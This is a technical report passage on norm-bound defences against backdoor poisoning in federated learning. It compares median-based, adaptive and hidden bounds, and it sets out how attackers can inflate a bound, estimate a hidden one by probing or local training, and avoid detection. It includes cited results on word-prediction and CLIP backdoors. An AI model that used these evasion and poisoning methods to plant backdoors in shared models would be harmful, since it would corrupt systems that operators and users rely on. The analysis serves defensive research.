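Compromised clients can raise any bound computed from the clients' norms by sending very long updates. If a fraction a of the round's clients does so, a bound set at the p-quantile of all norms equals the p/(1 − a) quantile of the honest ones. Once a exceeds 1 − p, the bound falls among the compromised clients' norms, and they can raise it as far as they like. The table shows the effect in the running example.

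| Compromised clients out of 100 | Median | 1.5 × median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.52 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 1.55 | no limit |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.59 | no limit |
| 30 | 1.27 | 1.90 | no limit |
| 45 | 1.76 | 2.63 | no limit |
| 50 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Setting the bound at the 95th percentile of update norms restricts few honest clients, but six compromised clients in a round of 100 can remove its protection completely. If the bound is set at the median instead, ten compromised clients can raise it by only 6 percent.

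Clients can also lie under the one-bit method, but they can move the bound only gradually. With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, S can rise by at most about 11 percent per round, even if every client reports that its update was too long. With p = 0.95 and 10 percent of clients lying, the bound first rises past all the honest norms. It then grows by about 1 percent per round, doubling every 70 rounds or so, which would give an operator who watches the bound time to notice.

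### A multiple of the median

Lycklama and colleagues recommend setting the bound at r times the current median norm, where r is a small number that the operator tunes. They reject the mean because a single client can distort it. In the running example, suppose the server clips to the mean norm, the 99 honest norms average about 1, and one attacker sends an update of norm 5,000. The mean rises to about 51, so the server clips the attacker's update only to 51. That update still moves the model by 0.51 and plants the backdoor in one round.

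The median stays within the range of honest norms as long as fewer than half of the round's clients are compromised. But a bound at the median would affect half of all updates, and Lycklama and colleagues warn that discarding them would drastically slow training. Multiplying the median by r raises the bound above most honest norms and keeps the median's resistance to outliers. In the running example, a bound with r = 1.5 affects 17 percent of honest updates instead of 50 percent.

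In the RoFL experiments, r = 1.5 stopped the attack on both tasks without slowing training. The bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for handwritten digits, a factor of 3.6, and from 1.96 to 2.81 for CIFAR-10. A fixed bound would therefore have loosened much more on the digits than on CIFAR-10. The operator still has to tune r, though Lycklama and colleagues expect r to depend less on the model than a fixed norm does.

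Under secure aggregation, clients can report their own norms, and Lycklama and colleagues argue that the server doesn't need to verify the reports because the median is robust to false ones. They consider the loss of privacy marginal and note that cryptographic protocols can approximate the median without revealing individual norms.

The limit of one half applies to each round, not to the whole population, which matters when rounds are small. If an attacker controls 20 percent of a large population and the server draws ten clients at random each round, about one round in 30 will include at least five compromised clients, enough to raise the median without limit. An operator with small rounds can make this less likely by pooling norms from several recent rounds.

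Compromised clients can also lower the bound by sending tiny updates or reporting tiny norms. In the running example, 45 compromised clients out of 100 would pull the median from 1.0 down to about 0.57. Lowering the bound can slow training, but it does not directly help the attacker plant a backdoor, because it also tightens the limit on the attacker's updates.

### Other adaptive rules

In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a fixed bound is hard to set because honest norms fluctuate when training starts from scratch. In their version of norm clipping, the server drops the largest and smallest updates each round and uses the average norm of the rest as the bound. This weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets but failed on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset. At round 10, honest norms were about 1.2 on FEMNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They attribute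 the failure to the larger honest norms, which made the bound too high to restrict the poisoned updates. A bound that closely matches honest norms can therefore still be too loose if those norms are large compared with the change a backdoor needs.

A trimmed average can also fail if there are more attackers than updates trimmed from each end. For example, if the server removes one update from each end and two attackers send enormous updates, one of these remains in the average and can raise the bound without limit.

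It also matters which round's norms the server uses to set the bound. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median of one round's norms as the bound for the next. The server can then announce the bound before clients train, which it must do if honest clients are to clip their own updates. But the bound lags behind changes in honest norms, and attackers can inflate it in one round so that they can send larger poisoned updates in the next. This delay helps attackers when the server rejects updates that exceed the bound. If the server instead computes the bound from the current round, it discards the oversized updates that raised the bound, so those updates cannot also carry the backdoor.

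### How papers from 2025 and 2026 set the bound

Several recent papers use the median itself, usually with clipping. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), the server first removes updates that look suspicious for reasons other than length, then clips the rest to their median norm. The clipping is necessary because the first check cannot detect an unusually long update. Attackers have less chance to shift this median if the check works, but if it wrongly removes honest clients with long updates, the bound will be too tight.

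Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) also clip to the median in *SABRE-FL*. Their clients train only a prompt, a short set of input vectors that adapts the image-and-text model CLIP to a new task. A quarter of the clients were compromised. The median bound lowered backdoor accuracy from 41.7 to 22.0 percent on photographs of flowers and from 93.9 to 86.2 percent on aircraft. On pets, backdoor accuracy was higher with the bound (22.5 percent) than without it (16.3 percent). The attackers poisoned their training images but did not scale their updates, so the updates probably had norms close to those of honest ones, leaving even a tight bound little to remove.

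Zhang, Fang and colleagues have the server first filter updates by the distances between them, then scale down any remaining update whose norm exceeds the median to the smallest norm in the round. They reason that a poisoned update clipped only to the median would still have a larger norm than many honest ones. They report that this rule made their filters considerably more robust, particularly FoolsGold, which looks for clients that send similar updates.

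The rule has two weaknesses against an attacker who knows it. First, the server does not shrink an update with a norm just below the median, so the attacker can push the model as far as ordinary clipping to the median would allow. Second, the minimum, unlike the median, is not robust to outliers. If a single compromised client sent an update close to zero, the server would shrink every accepted update above the median almost to nothing, including those of many honest clients.

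Lian and colleagues kept their bound fixed at the median from the 300 attack-free rounds. They also added noise, at a level meant to reduce clean accuracy by no more than one percentage point. They then tested the defence with 100 clients, four of them compromised, and ten clients per round. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Backdoor accuracy without a defence | Backdoor accuracy with clipping and noise |
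|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 92.0 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, convolutional network | 94.4 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 71.5 |

Calibrating the bound on clean accuracy protects the main task, but it cannot show whether the defence stops a backdoor. This procedure nearly eliminated the backdoor on one dataset and left most of it in place on the other two.

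### Combining a moving bound with fixed limits

An operator can limit the damage from a manipulated median by also setting a fixed ceiling on the bound. To choose the ceiling, the operator does a trial run with trusted or simulated clients to measure how honest norms change during training, then sets the ceiling slightly above the highest value that 1.5 times the median reached. In production, the server uses the lower of the ceiling and 1.5 times the current median. With a ceiling of 2 in the running example, 45 compromised clients could raise the bound from 1.5 to 2, but not to 2.63. A floor chosen in the same way prevents clients from stalling training by reporting tiny norms.

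If the moving bound reaches either limit, the operator should find out why before changing that limit. The norms of honest updates can rise for ordinary reasons, such as a new client learning rate or a change in the data, and the trial run then no longer describes the system.

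## Who can know the bound, and what secrecy is worth

If the server rejects oversized updates, an attacker who has to guess the bound S can lose influence by guessing too high or too low. With S = 2, an update of norm 2.1 is rejected and has no effect, while one of norm 1.4 is accepted but has 30 percent less effect than one of norm 2. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a server may hide its bound, and they assume that the server bans a client caught exceeding it.

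A lost update matters most to an attacker whom the server seldom selects. In a large phone deployment, the attacker may be selected only once in about a hundred rounds, and a wrong guess about the bound wastes that chance. The survey *Federated and Transfer Learning* (2022) makes the general case for this kind of defence, which it calls moving target defence. An operator who keeps changing parts of the system makes it harder for intruders to work out its state or estimate what an attack will require.

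These advantages depend on the attacker not knowing the bound S and on the server rejecting oversized updates. Many deployments have to tell every client the bound, and many others clip oversized updates instead of rejecting them.

### Private training sends the bound to every client

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person. In federated learning, the usual method clips each client's update to a maximum norm, then adds enough random noise to hide any update of that size. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) introduced the standard algorithm, in which clients clip their own updates before returning them. *DP-LAC* (2026) still calls this algorithm the de facto choice for private federated learning.

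The noise that the server adds to the sum of the updates has a standard deviation of

σ = z · S

for each parameter, where the multiplier z sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. With S = 2 and z = 1, each entry of the sum receives noise with a standard deviation of 2, or 0.02 once the server divides by 100 clients. The guarantee does not depend on hiding S, so publishing the bound costs no privacy. Hiding it would be difficult in any case, because anyone who knows z and can measure the noise can work out S.

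In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022), the client trains on one batch of data, measures how far its model has moved from the global model, pulls it back to distance S if it has gone further, and continues with the next batch. An honest client must know S to do this. A compromised client can skip the clipping, so a server that can read the updates should clip them again. This second clipping leaves honest updates unchanged.

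If the server can read the updates, it could also do all the clipping itself and keep the bound secret. The privacy guarantee requires only that someone clips the updates before noise is added. But clients would have to trust the server with their unclipped updates, and this would not work with secure aggregation.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack against private training with 1,000 clients per round. Their attacker trained without clipping, then scaled the finished update to fit the announced bound. The attack still worked for some backdoor sentences when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients. For five of the ten sentences, however, knowing the bound did not help the attacker, because the backdoored model was too far from the global model to fit within a bound of 15.

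### A client cannot prove that it meets an unknown bound

The client must also know S to produce the norm proofs used with secure aggregation. *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF* (Chen and Patton, 2024), a draft specification by engineers at Apple and Cloudflare, lists the L2 bound among the parameters that users of the protocol must set.

The client must show that its squared norm lies between 0 and S². It writes two numbers in binary: the squared norm, and S² minus the squared norm. If S is 10 and the squared norm is 83, the numbers are 83 and 17. Without seeing either number, the servers check that both have a fixed number of digits, that every digit is 0 or 1, and that the two numbers add up to 100. A client with a squared norm of 120 would need −20 as its second number, which it cannot write in that form. An honest client needs to know S to calculate the second number.

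Chen and Patton last revised the draft in February 2025. It has since expired and is not an internet standard, but other norm proofs also use S in the client's calculation. A few protocols instead have several servers jointly apply the filter to encrypted updates, which could keep the bound from clients.

A proof that checks the norm too loosely does far more harm than announcing the bound. Rothblum and colleagues report that an earlier protocol, which verified norms only approximately, might accept vectors with 50 times the intended norm even when its designers tolerated error rates of 1 percent. With S = 2, that protocol would accept an update of norm 100, twice what the attacker in the running example needs to plant the backdoor in a single round.

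### Under clipping, the attacker can do without the value

Clipping scales any oversized update down to the bound S, so an attacker who doesn't know S can send an update large enough to exceed it. Drawing S at random makes no difference on average. If S varies uniformly between 1.5 and 2.5, clipping leaves oversized updates with an average norm of 2, as a fixed bound of 2 would.

The adaptive attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* scales each update to exactly the bound and knows every honest update in the round before sending its own. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one such attacker reached 90 percent backdoor accuracy against norm clipping, while main-task accuracy stayed at 88 percent. The attacker could have reached the bound without knowing it or the honest updates, by sending a longer update in the same direction for the server to scale down.

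Knowing S could still help an attacker choose a better direction, because the best direction may differ between short and long updates. Sun and colleagues therefore had their attacker train within the bound from the start. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that training without a limit and scaling the result afterwards was more effective against filters that check only size. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them how much knowing S helps, but any benefit is probably small compared with that of avoiding rejection.

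The rule used by Zhang, Fang and colleagues, which clips any update with a norm above the median to the round's smallest norm, does penalise overshooting. In the running example, the median is 1.0 and the smallest of 100 honest norms would typically be about 0.35, so an attacker who overshoots the median would lose about two thirds of the influence available just below it. An attacker who is unsure of the bound is therefore at a disadvantage under this rule, even though the server never rejects an update for its length.

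### The price of a randomised bound

If the server rejects updates whose norm exceeds the bound, it can make the bound unpredictable by drawing a new one each round. Sun and colleagues briefly mention that a threshold could be "chosen in randomized fashion", but they did not test the idea. No later experiment with a randomised norm bound appears to have been published, so this report has to rely on a calculation instead.

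Suppose the server draws S uniformly between 1.5 and 2.5 and rejects any update above it. The attacker knows the range but not the draw. An update of norm s has full effect if S is at least s and no effect otherwise, so its expected influence is

s · P(S ≥ s)

which equals s · (2.5 − s) for any s between 1.5 and 2.5.

| Norm the attacker sends | Chance of acceptance | Expected accepted norm | Average push on the global model per round |
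|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 1.50 | 0.0150 |
| 1.75 | 75% | 1.31 | 0.0131 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| 2.25 | 25% | 0.56 | 0.0056 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The attacker does best with updates of norm 1.5, the bottom of the range, where every update passes. Its influence is then a quarter lower than it would be with a known bound of 2. If the attacker's updates add up from round to round, the attacker needs 34 rounds instead of 25 to move the model by the 0.5 that the backdoor requires.

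An attacker who wrongly believes that the bound is always 2 does worse, because the server rejects half of its updates. Against a careful attacker, though, hiding the bound helps much less than the filter itself. A bound of 2 cuts the largest useful update from 50 to 2, and hiding the bound cuts it further to 1.5.

A wider range reduces the attacker's expected influence more. If S varies uniformly between 1 and 3, the attacker's best choice of norm is again 1.5, but the server now accepts such an update only three times in four, and the expected influence falls to 1.125. The attacker risks rejection because avoiding it entirely would mean sending updates of norm 1, with an expected influence of only 1.

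### What the randomness costs honest clients

Honest clients cannot see the drawn bound either. With the log-normal norms assumed earlier, a bound drawn between 1.5 and 2.5 rejects 6.3 percent of honest updates on average, compared with 5 percent for a fixed bound of 2. The share varies from round to round, from 1.5 percent when S is 2.5 to 17 percent when S is 1.5. The average is only slightly worse than with the fixed bound, but the gap is larger when compared with what an announced bound could achieve.

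| Rule | Attacker's best expected norm | Honest updates rejected | Honest length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection, fixed bound of 2 | 2.0 | 5% | 11% |
| Rejection, hidden bound between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 | 6% | 13% |
| Rejection, fixed bound of 1.5 | 1.5 | 17% | 29% |
| Clipping, announced bound of 2 | 2.0 | none | 2% |
| Clipping, announced bound of 1.5 | 1.5 | none | 6% |

The attacker knows the fixed bounds, and in the rejection rows the honest clients do not clip their own updates. If the server must reject and honest clients cannot clip, randomising the bound is clearly better than lowering it to 1.5. Both hold the attacker to 1.5, but honest clients lose less than half as much of their update length under randomising. Clipping at an announced bound of 1.5 also holds the attacker to 1.5, and honest clients lose only 6 percent of their length, compared with 13 percent under randomising.

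This advantage does not depend on the particular numbers. Let M be the attacker's best expected influence against a hidden bound S, which is the largest value of s · P(S ≥ s). An honest update of norm x passes with probability P(S ≥ x), so it contributes x · P(S ≥ x) on average. This is at most x, because a probability is at most 1, and at most M, because M is the maximum. If the server instead announces a bound of M and clips to it, the update keeps a norm equal to the smaller of x and M. Every honest client therefore has at least as much average influence under the announced bound as under the hidden one, while the attacker gets M in both cases.

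With the wider range of 1 to 3, M is 1.125. Honest clients lose 19 percent of their update length under the hidden bound and 16 percent under clipping at an announced 1.125. In terms of average influence, an operator who can clip gains nothing by hiding a rejection bound from an attacker who knows its distribution. The same holds if the server can only reject but honest clients know the bound, because they can clip their own updates before sending them.

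The calculation leaves out bans, but including them would not strengthen the case for secrecy, because an attacker who always sends norm 1.5 never exceeds the bound. Honest clients sometimes do, and so risk being banned. If their norms varied independently from round to round and the server banned a client after one rejection, it would ban about half the honest clients within ten appearances each. In practice, the bans would fall mostly on clients whose data regularly produce updates with large norms.

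A violation is much better evidence of cheating when the bound is announced than when it is hidden. In RoFL, a system built by Lycklama and colleagues, the server can reasonably flag a client whose norm proof fails, because an honest client knows the bound and can always clip its update to it. If the bound is hidden, the server cannot tell whether a violation came from an attacker who guessed the bound wrong or an honest client with unusual data.

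### Kerckhoffs's principle and secret values

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if it fell into enemy hands. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer assumes the attacker knows everything about the system except the key. The key is the part kept secret because it is easy to replace if it leaks, while replacing the design may require new equipment and software everywhere.

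Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. They write about inputs crafted to fool a trained model, not about poisoned training, but the reasoning carries over. A defender should assume that the attacker knows the method. The defender may keep a small amount of information secret, provided that it meets two conditions:

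- The defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks.
- An attacker who interacts with the system cannot extract it.

They accept randomness that is redrawn each time, even if the attacker knows its distribution. They reject adding one fixed random vector to a model's outputs, because an attacker could recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

By this standard, an operator would be unwise to rely on hiding that the server filters updates by norm. The method has been public for years, and the operator could not quickly replace it if someone disclosed its use.

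A fixed secret bound does little better. The server can change it at any time, but only within a narrow range, because a useful bound has to be close to the norms of honest updates. A cryptographic key can take an enormous number of equally good values, and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. In the running example, though, an attacker who guesses 1.5 when the bound is 2 already has three quarters of the available influence. A fixed bound also fails the second condition, because the attacker can learn about it from the server's responses and from the norms of honest updates.

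Drawing a new bound each round satisfies both conditions. But, as in the calculation above, the attacker doesn't need the exact value when a cautious choice works almost as well.

A bound based on the current round's norms is also somewhat unpredictable, even without deliberate randomness. With 100 honest clients in the running example, the median varies by about 5 percent from round to round because clients are selected at random. Suppose the server rejects updates with norms above 1.5 times the median, and the attacker knows this rule and the distribution of honest norms but not this round's updates. The attacker's best choice is then a norm of about 1.34, which passes about 98 percent of the time. The attacker's expected influence is 1.31, about an eighth less than if it knew the bound exactly. The operator gets this benefit without extra effort from a rule chosen for other reasons, but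 the benefit shrinks as the number of clients per round grows and disappears if the server announces the bound before clients train.

Hiding a bound is separate from preventing attackers from changing it. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) argues that attackers cannot control a median bound even if they know every update, as long as most clients are honest. A large minority can still shift the median, but the protection comes from the honest majority, so it holds even when the attacker knows the rule and the bound's value.

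### When to conceal the bound

Supporters of hiding the bound S can fairly argue that it makes attacks harder with almost no effort from the operator. If the server reads every update and does all the filtering itself, no client needs to know S, so the operator has no reason to publish it. If the server also rejects updates that exceed S, an attacker who doesn't know the bound has to send smaller updates, spend effort estimating S, or risk having an update rejected.

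Lycklama and colleagues, by contrast, count it as an advantage that norm bounds do "not require obfuscation", meaning that the protection still holds when the attacker knows the bound. Their experiments assume that all clients know the bound, and they designed their attacks to take it into account. In the single-round tests, bounds of 4.0 for handwritten digits and 5.0 for CIFAR-10 stopped all three adaptive attacks they tried. Those backdoors targeted common inputs, 7s and green cars, so the result supports their view only for targets of that kind.

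The two views conflict only where secrecy would prevent something useful. Clients cannot clip their own updates to a hidden bound or prove that they comply with it, and the server cannot fairly ban them for exceeding it. An operator who needs client-side clipping, proofs of compliance or bans should announce the bound. Otherwise the operator can keep it private, but should choose a value that would still be acceptable if it leaked.

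An operator who relies on secrecy may choose a looser bound than they otherwise would. Suppose the operator sets S to 5 to avoid rejecting honest clients and expects attackers to stay near 2 because they don't know the bound. If it leaks, an attacker can push the model by 0.05 per round instead of 0.02 and cover the distance of 0.5 in 10 rounds instead of 25. If the operator had instead chosen a bound of 2 and hidden it, a leak would give an attacker who had cautiously stayed at 1.5 only a third more influence.

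## How an attacker estimates a hidden bound

In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe two ways to estimate a bound S that the server hides. The attacker can send increasingly large updates from one compromised client until the server bans it, or can train ordinary models locally, measure their norms and work out where a sensible operator would set S.

### Probing until the server bans a client

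Suppose the hidden bound S is 2. A compromised client sends an update of norm 1.0, then makes each later update 10 percent larger than the one before. The first eight pass, the last with norm 1.95. The ninth has norm 2.14, and the server bans the client. The attacker has lost one client but now knows that S lies between 1.95 and 2.14, and its other clients can use that range.

Probing requires no knowledge of the model or its task, but the attacker needs at least one client it can lose, enough turns for that client, and some way to notice when it is banned. The server receives updates from one client whose norms rise until one exceeds the bound. Each probe before the last looks ordinary on its own, since more than 5 percent of honest updates in the running example have norms above 1.95.

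In a large phone deployment, the attacker's main obstacle is how rarely the server selects any one phone. If the server draws 100 clients per round from ten million, each phone is selected about once in 100,000 rounds, so sending nine probes from the same phone would take about 900,000 rounds. An attacker who controls 0.01 percent of the population has 1,000 phones, and one of them is selected about once in 100 rounds, nearly always a different one. Spread across these phones, the nine probes would take about 900 rounds. The attacker would also find it hard to tell whether a phone had been banned, because it wouldn't expect the same phone to be selected again.

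Losing a phone matters less to the attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a device an attacker could buy and break into costs about $25, though they add the costs of avoiding detection and of paying engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. In a group of 50 hospitals that all take part in every round, the same nine probes would take nine rounds. But each hospital is an organisation with a contract and professionally maintained software, so an attacker who has compromised one will be reluctant to lose it.

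### Estimating honest norms by local training

The second method relies on the server's need to accept honest updates that lie far from the global model, because federated learning is meant to benefit from unusual data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that the server has to avoid rejecting most honest clients, so an attacker can assume the bound S lies near the top of the range of honest norms.

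The attacker finds that range by training several models from the current global model, as honest clients would, and measuring how far each one moves. None of this is visible to the server. The attacker needs a copy of the global model, which every selected client receives, and enough knowledge of the task to produce realistic training data.

An attacker who trains a few models on ordinary data would mostly see norms from the middle of the honest range, but wants one near the top. For word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest training on relatively hard examples, such as common openings with rare endings, which gave the largest norms in their backdoor tests. In their example, an attacker who used the mean norm of models trained this way as its estimate of S would send updates longer than about 95 percent of honest ones. The example covers one model and one set of Reddit posts, and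 it compares the estimate with honest norms, not with a bound an operator chose independently.

Published filters support the assumption about where S lies. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) describes a filter that gives each client's model a score for its L2 deviation, fits a normal distribution to the scores, and removes any model more than λ standard deviations above the mean. The chance of removing an honest client is at most

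e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

which is 2.7 percent for λ = 2 and 0.15 percent for λ = 3. A three-standard-deviation rule applied to the norms in the running example would set S at about 2.5. An attacker who assumed the 95th percentile would send updates of norm 2.0 and lose about a fifth of the available influence. The assumption fails when the server sets S at the median, as several recent papers do, but those servers usually clip, so overestimating S costs the attacker nothing.

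The attacker can also combine the two methods. If local training suggests that S is unlikely to be below 1.6, the attacker can start probing there. With the same 10 percent steps, it needs four or five probes instead of nine, which gives the server a shorter series of probes to notice.

### Why a rough estimate is enough

An accepted update's influence is proportional to its norm. If the bound S is 2.0 and the attacker guesses 1.8, each update loses 10 percent of its influence, and the attacker needs 28 rounds instead of 25 to move the model by the 0.5 the backdoor requires. A guess of 1.0 only doubles the number of rounds. Because guessing too high risks rejection, a careful attacker chooses a low estimate.

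The safety margin depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the attacker trains 20 local models whose norms follow the honest distribution in the running example, and knows that S is at the 95th percentile. Its estimate will typically be off by about 14 percent. If it aims below the estimate by the best safety margin, it keeps on average 74 percent of the influence it would have if it knew S exactly. With 100 local models it keeps 86 percent, so training five times as many models gains only 12 percentage points.

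A smaller malicious update can also be enough. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the scaling factor of their word-prediction attack, for which a factor of 100 replaces the global model completely. Backdoor accuracy stayed high at smaller factors. Those runs had no norm bound, but they suggest that an attacker need not send the largest update that a filter would accept.

*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) directly tests wrong guesses. It attacks a server that clips updates by sending updates built to fit a guessed bound. The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds by lowering main-task accuracy. The table gives that accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10. Each round had 50 clients, 10 percent of them compromised, and the attacker could not see honest clients' updates. Without an attack, accuracy was 66 percent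 with a bound of 10 and 64 percent with a bound of 100. Guessing classes at random gives 10 percent.

| True bound | Guess of 0.1 | Guess of 1 | Guess of 10 | Guess of 100 | Guess of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62 | 64 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 62 | 56 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Guesses that were too high worked at least as well as the right one, as expected under clipping. A guess of one tenth of the bound failed when the bound was 10 but succeeded when it was 100, because updates of norm 10 were already large enough to ruin the model. The attacker therefore needs an estimate of S that is large enough for its purpose, even if it is far from S. If the server rejected oversized updates instead of clipping them, low guesses should give the same results, but high guesses would fail.

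Yang and colleagues also planted backdoors against FLAME, which clips updates to the median norm and then filters them by direction. With 5 percent of clients compromised, they compared an attacker who knew FLAME's rules and the honest updates with one who knew neither. Without this knowledge, backdoor accuracy fell from 84 to 66 percent on Fashion-MNIST, from 75 to 50 on CIFAR-10 and from 89 to 74 on FEMNIST, but the backdoor still worked on all three datasets. The second attacker lacked knowledge of the whole defence, so hiding the norm bound can explain only part of the drop.

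### Attackers who never learn the server's settings

Recent attack papers often assume that the attacker does not know the server's bound. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) makes this assumption about clipping thresholds and tests its attack against a range of plausible defences. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) keeps each poisoned model within a region around the global model. According to the paper, the best size for this region depends on the defence, so knowing the filter still helps the attacker somewhat.

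*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, the 2026 paper on the FedMAST defence, tests an adaptive attacker who cannot see the server's thresholds or the current honest updates. The attacker trains local stand-ins for honest clients, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed, but scales the malicious update toward the stand-ins' median norm rather than the top of their range. In the running example, this would give up half the influence available at S = 2. The attacker accepts that loss because FedMAST checks many properties besides the norm, but matches the stand-ins less closely if the backdoor becomes too weak. The attack reached 26 percent backdoor accuracy against FLAME and under 1 percent against FedMAST.

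*XFED*, also from 2026, describes an attack that estimates how much honest updates vary without using local stand-ins. Each compromised client makes the estimate from the differences between successive global models, using medians so that a few unusual rounds don't distort it. The clients cannot communicate with one another and know nothing about the defence. The attack never tests the filter, so it leaves no series of probes. With 20 percent of clients compromised, it substantially lowered accuracy under most of the defences tested, though a server that compared updates with a small trusted dataset largely resisted it.

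The paper acknowledges that the estimate depends on training having run long enough for honest clients' updates to stabilize. Honest updates also partly cancel when averaged, so an attacker who used the size of the global model's change as the typical honest norm could guess up to ten times too low in a round of 100 clients. XFED aims to lower overall accuracy, so its results do not show that the same estimate would be good enough to plant a backdoor.

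### What makes the estimate worse

An attacker with one compromised phone has only one person's data, which may be unrepresentative. In the running example, the middle 80 percent of honest norms run from 0.58 to 1.72. Suppose the attacker knows that the bound S is usually about twice the typical norm, and takes its own norm as typical. At the low end of that range, it would guess 1.17 for S and lose 42 percent of its influence. At the high end, it would guess 3.43, and the server would reject the update. An attacker with clients in several places, or with a good public dataset, can average out much of this error.

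The bound that Lycklama and colleagues set at 1.5 times the median ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on handwritten digits. An attacker who kept using 0.24 would have only 28 percent of the available influence when the bound was 0.86. If the attacker instead kept using 0.86 when the bound was 0.24, the server would reject every update the attacker sent. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), a survey, describes a detector whose threshold changes every round as hard for an adversary to understand. That description fits probing, whose results go out of date. A changing bound is much less of a problem for an attacker who estimates it by local training, because the attacker can repeat the training from each new global model, and a bound that follows honest norms will move with the attacker's own measurements.

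The simplest form of probing depends on a visible ban. If the server silently drops an oversized update and keeps selecting the client, the attacker has to look for the update's effect in the next global model. This can be easy, because the attacker knows the direction of its own update. In an average of 100 updates, an accepted update of norm 2 moves the model by 0.02 in that direction. If the model has a million parameters and the 99 honest updates point in unrelated directions, they move it by only about 0.0001 along the same line. Real honest updates are more alike, so the contrast is smaller.

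Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, built an untargeted attack that uses this kind of feedback. Their compromised clients push each parameter up or down in a random pattern that stays the same throughout training. The attacker then counts how many parameters have moved in the prescribed direction over dozens of rounds. If the server discarded the updates, about half the parameters will match by chance, which for a million parameters means 500,000, give or take about 500. A clear excess means that some of the updates got through. If there is no clear excess, the attacker makes its updates smaller. The test is sensitive but slow, and any updates the server discards in the meantime have no effect. Xie and colleagues also gave the attack many chances by using one fake client for every five genuine ones.

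Noise added for differential privacy hides the bound better than simply not announcing it. At z = 1, the noise described earlier randomly moves the global model by about 0.02 in any given direction, which is as far as one accepted update of norm 2 would move it. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing from one round, though repeated trials would still gradually reveal the bound. The benefit is mostly theoretical, because in private training the server usually announces S to every client.

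Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker sees the model in training only when the server selects a client the attacker controls. Phones make predictions with a separate copy, so querying that copy reveals nothing about the current round. An attacker with few compromised clients might get one turn in 100 rounds. It would then see the effect of each probe combined with 100 rounds of training, and probing would leave few turns for the attack itself. Local training needs only one recent copy of the model, so it is the more realistic way to estimate the bound in a large deployment.

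### Signs of probing

Local estimation happens entirely on the attacker's side, so the server can watch only for probing and for updates that use an estimate.

| Sign | Innocent causes | What the server must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| One client's norms rise from turn to turn | Chance, or a growing local dataset | Each norm and a stable identifier for its sender |
| One client's updates repeatedly exceed S | Unusual data | The same |
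| More norms just under S than the honest distribution predicts | Honest clients clipping to an announced bound | The norms, over many rounds |

A rising series of norms is strong evidence of probing only when it is long. If an honest client's norms vary independently, the chance that five in a row are in increasing order is 1 in 120, so about eight of 1,000 honest clients would look suspicious. For nine in a row, the chance is 1 in 362,880. An attacker can avoid producing such a series by spreading its probes over several clients or sending them out of order.

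Many systems cannot follow a client from round to round. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) assumes that clients send their updates anonymously, so the server cannot trace any one client's behavior. FedMAST instead requires a stable pseudonym for each client, but its evaluation doesn't show what happens if an attacker discards one identity and returns with another. Under secure aggregation, the server doesn't see the norms of individual updates.

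The operator can detect bunching below S without client identifiers. In the running example, about 1.4 honest updates per round of 100 have norms between 1.9 and 2.0. One attacker who sends an update in that range every round raises the average to 2.4, a change too small to notice in a single round. Over 50 rounds, though, the count rises from about 70 to about 120, far more than the chance variation of about 8. The operator should also look for narrow peaks at other norms, since a cautious attacker may settle on 1.6 or 1.7. An attacker who matches the median norm is much harder to find, because about nine honest updates per round already lie within 5 percent of it.

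### What each response costs

A permanent ban removes the client, but an attacker who notices the ban learns that the last update was too long. Honest clients can also be banned. In experiments, FedMAST rejected 69.2 percent of honest updates from the five groups of client data with the most wrongful rejections, against 13.5 percent for all honest clients. If the server banned any client after three rejections in a row, and rejections were independent, a client from one of those groups would have a 33 percent chance of a ban within its first three turns, compared with about 0.25 percent for a client with the average rate. In one run, the most frequently rejected clients had a mix of labels much like everyone else's, so the operator could not have identified them in advance from the labels. FedMAST rejects updates for many reasons besides length, and a plain norm filter may spread wrongful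 rejections more evenly.

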